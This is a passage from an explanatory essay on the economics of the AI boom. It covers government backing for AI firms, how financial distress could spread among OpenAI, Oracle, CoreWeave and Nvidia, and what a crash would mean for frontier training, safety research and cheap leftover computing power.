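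The American government would be unlikely to accept a refusal by investors that threatened the country's lead in AI. It could offer loans, guarantee debts or order computing power for the armed forces. After Amodei's essay, President Trump said he wanted to make sure the United States stayed ahead. China's state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese technology. In the 1980s, Japan's computer project led Britain and the United States to restore money they had cut from AI.

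Officials would have less reason to rescue one failing company. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no bailout because the country had at least five leading AI developers and others would replace any that failed.

### Could everyone stop paying at once?

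Because AI companies, their suppliers and their lenders depend on one another, trouble at one could spread quickly. Suppose OpenAI couldn't raise enough money and told Oracle, which is building data centres for it, that it would need less computing power. Oracle's lenders would worry about their loans and charge more for new ones. Banks would then examine CoreWeave more closely because it has similar customers. Both companies would order fewer chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia would have less money to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic.

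Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, said on 14 September that the leases, debts and power contracts would remain even if demand for computing grew more slowly. These commitments are the main reason a modest disappointment could become a general withdrawal. A company that owes billions of dollars a month may have to sell assets immediately instead of waiting for a better year, as a company with few fixed bills can, and this lowers prices for everyone else.

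Such a withdrawal would almost certainly be a market crash. Each lender would leave to protect its own money, without coordinating with the others or caring whether AI was dangerous. Campaigners might set off a crash if they persuaded a large bank to stop lending when investors were nervous, as Chase Manhattan's decision to stop lending did in South Africa in 1985. But they couldn't control how far it spread or when it ended, since investors who left because of the price would come back once prices were low enough.

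A crash would probably hit frontier training harder than serving customers. A company short of cash will keep the products customers pay for and postpone research that may earn something in two years. Safety research might be among the first things cut. Anthropic would have a lot to postpone, since at least 66% of its computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

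The computers used for AI would still exist after a crash in investment. When the telecommunications boom ended in 2001 and 2002, companies that had borrowed to lay fibre-optic cables went bankrupt, and new owners bought the networks very cheaply. AI chips lose their value much faster than cables, but for a few years after a crash, a laboratory with money could rent them at a fraction of today's price. Microsoft, Google or a government would be well placed to do that.
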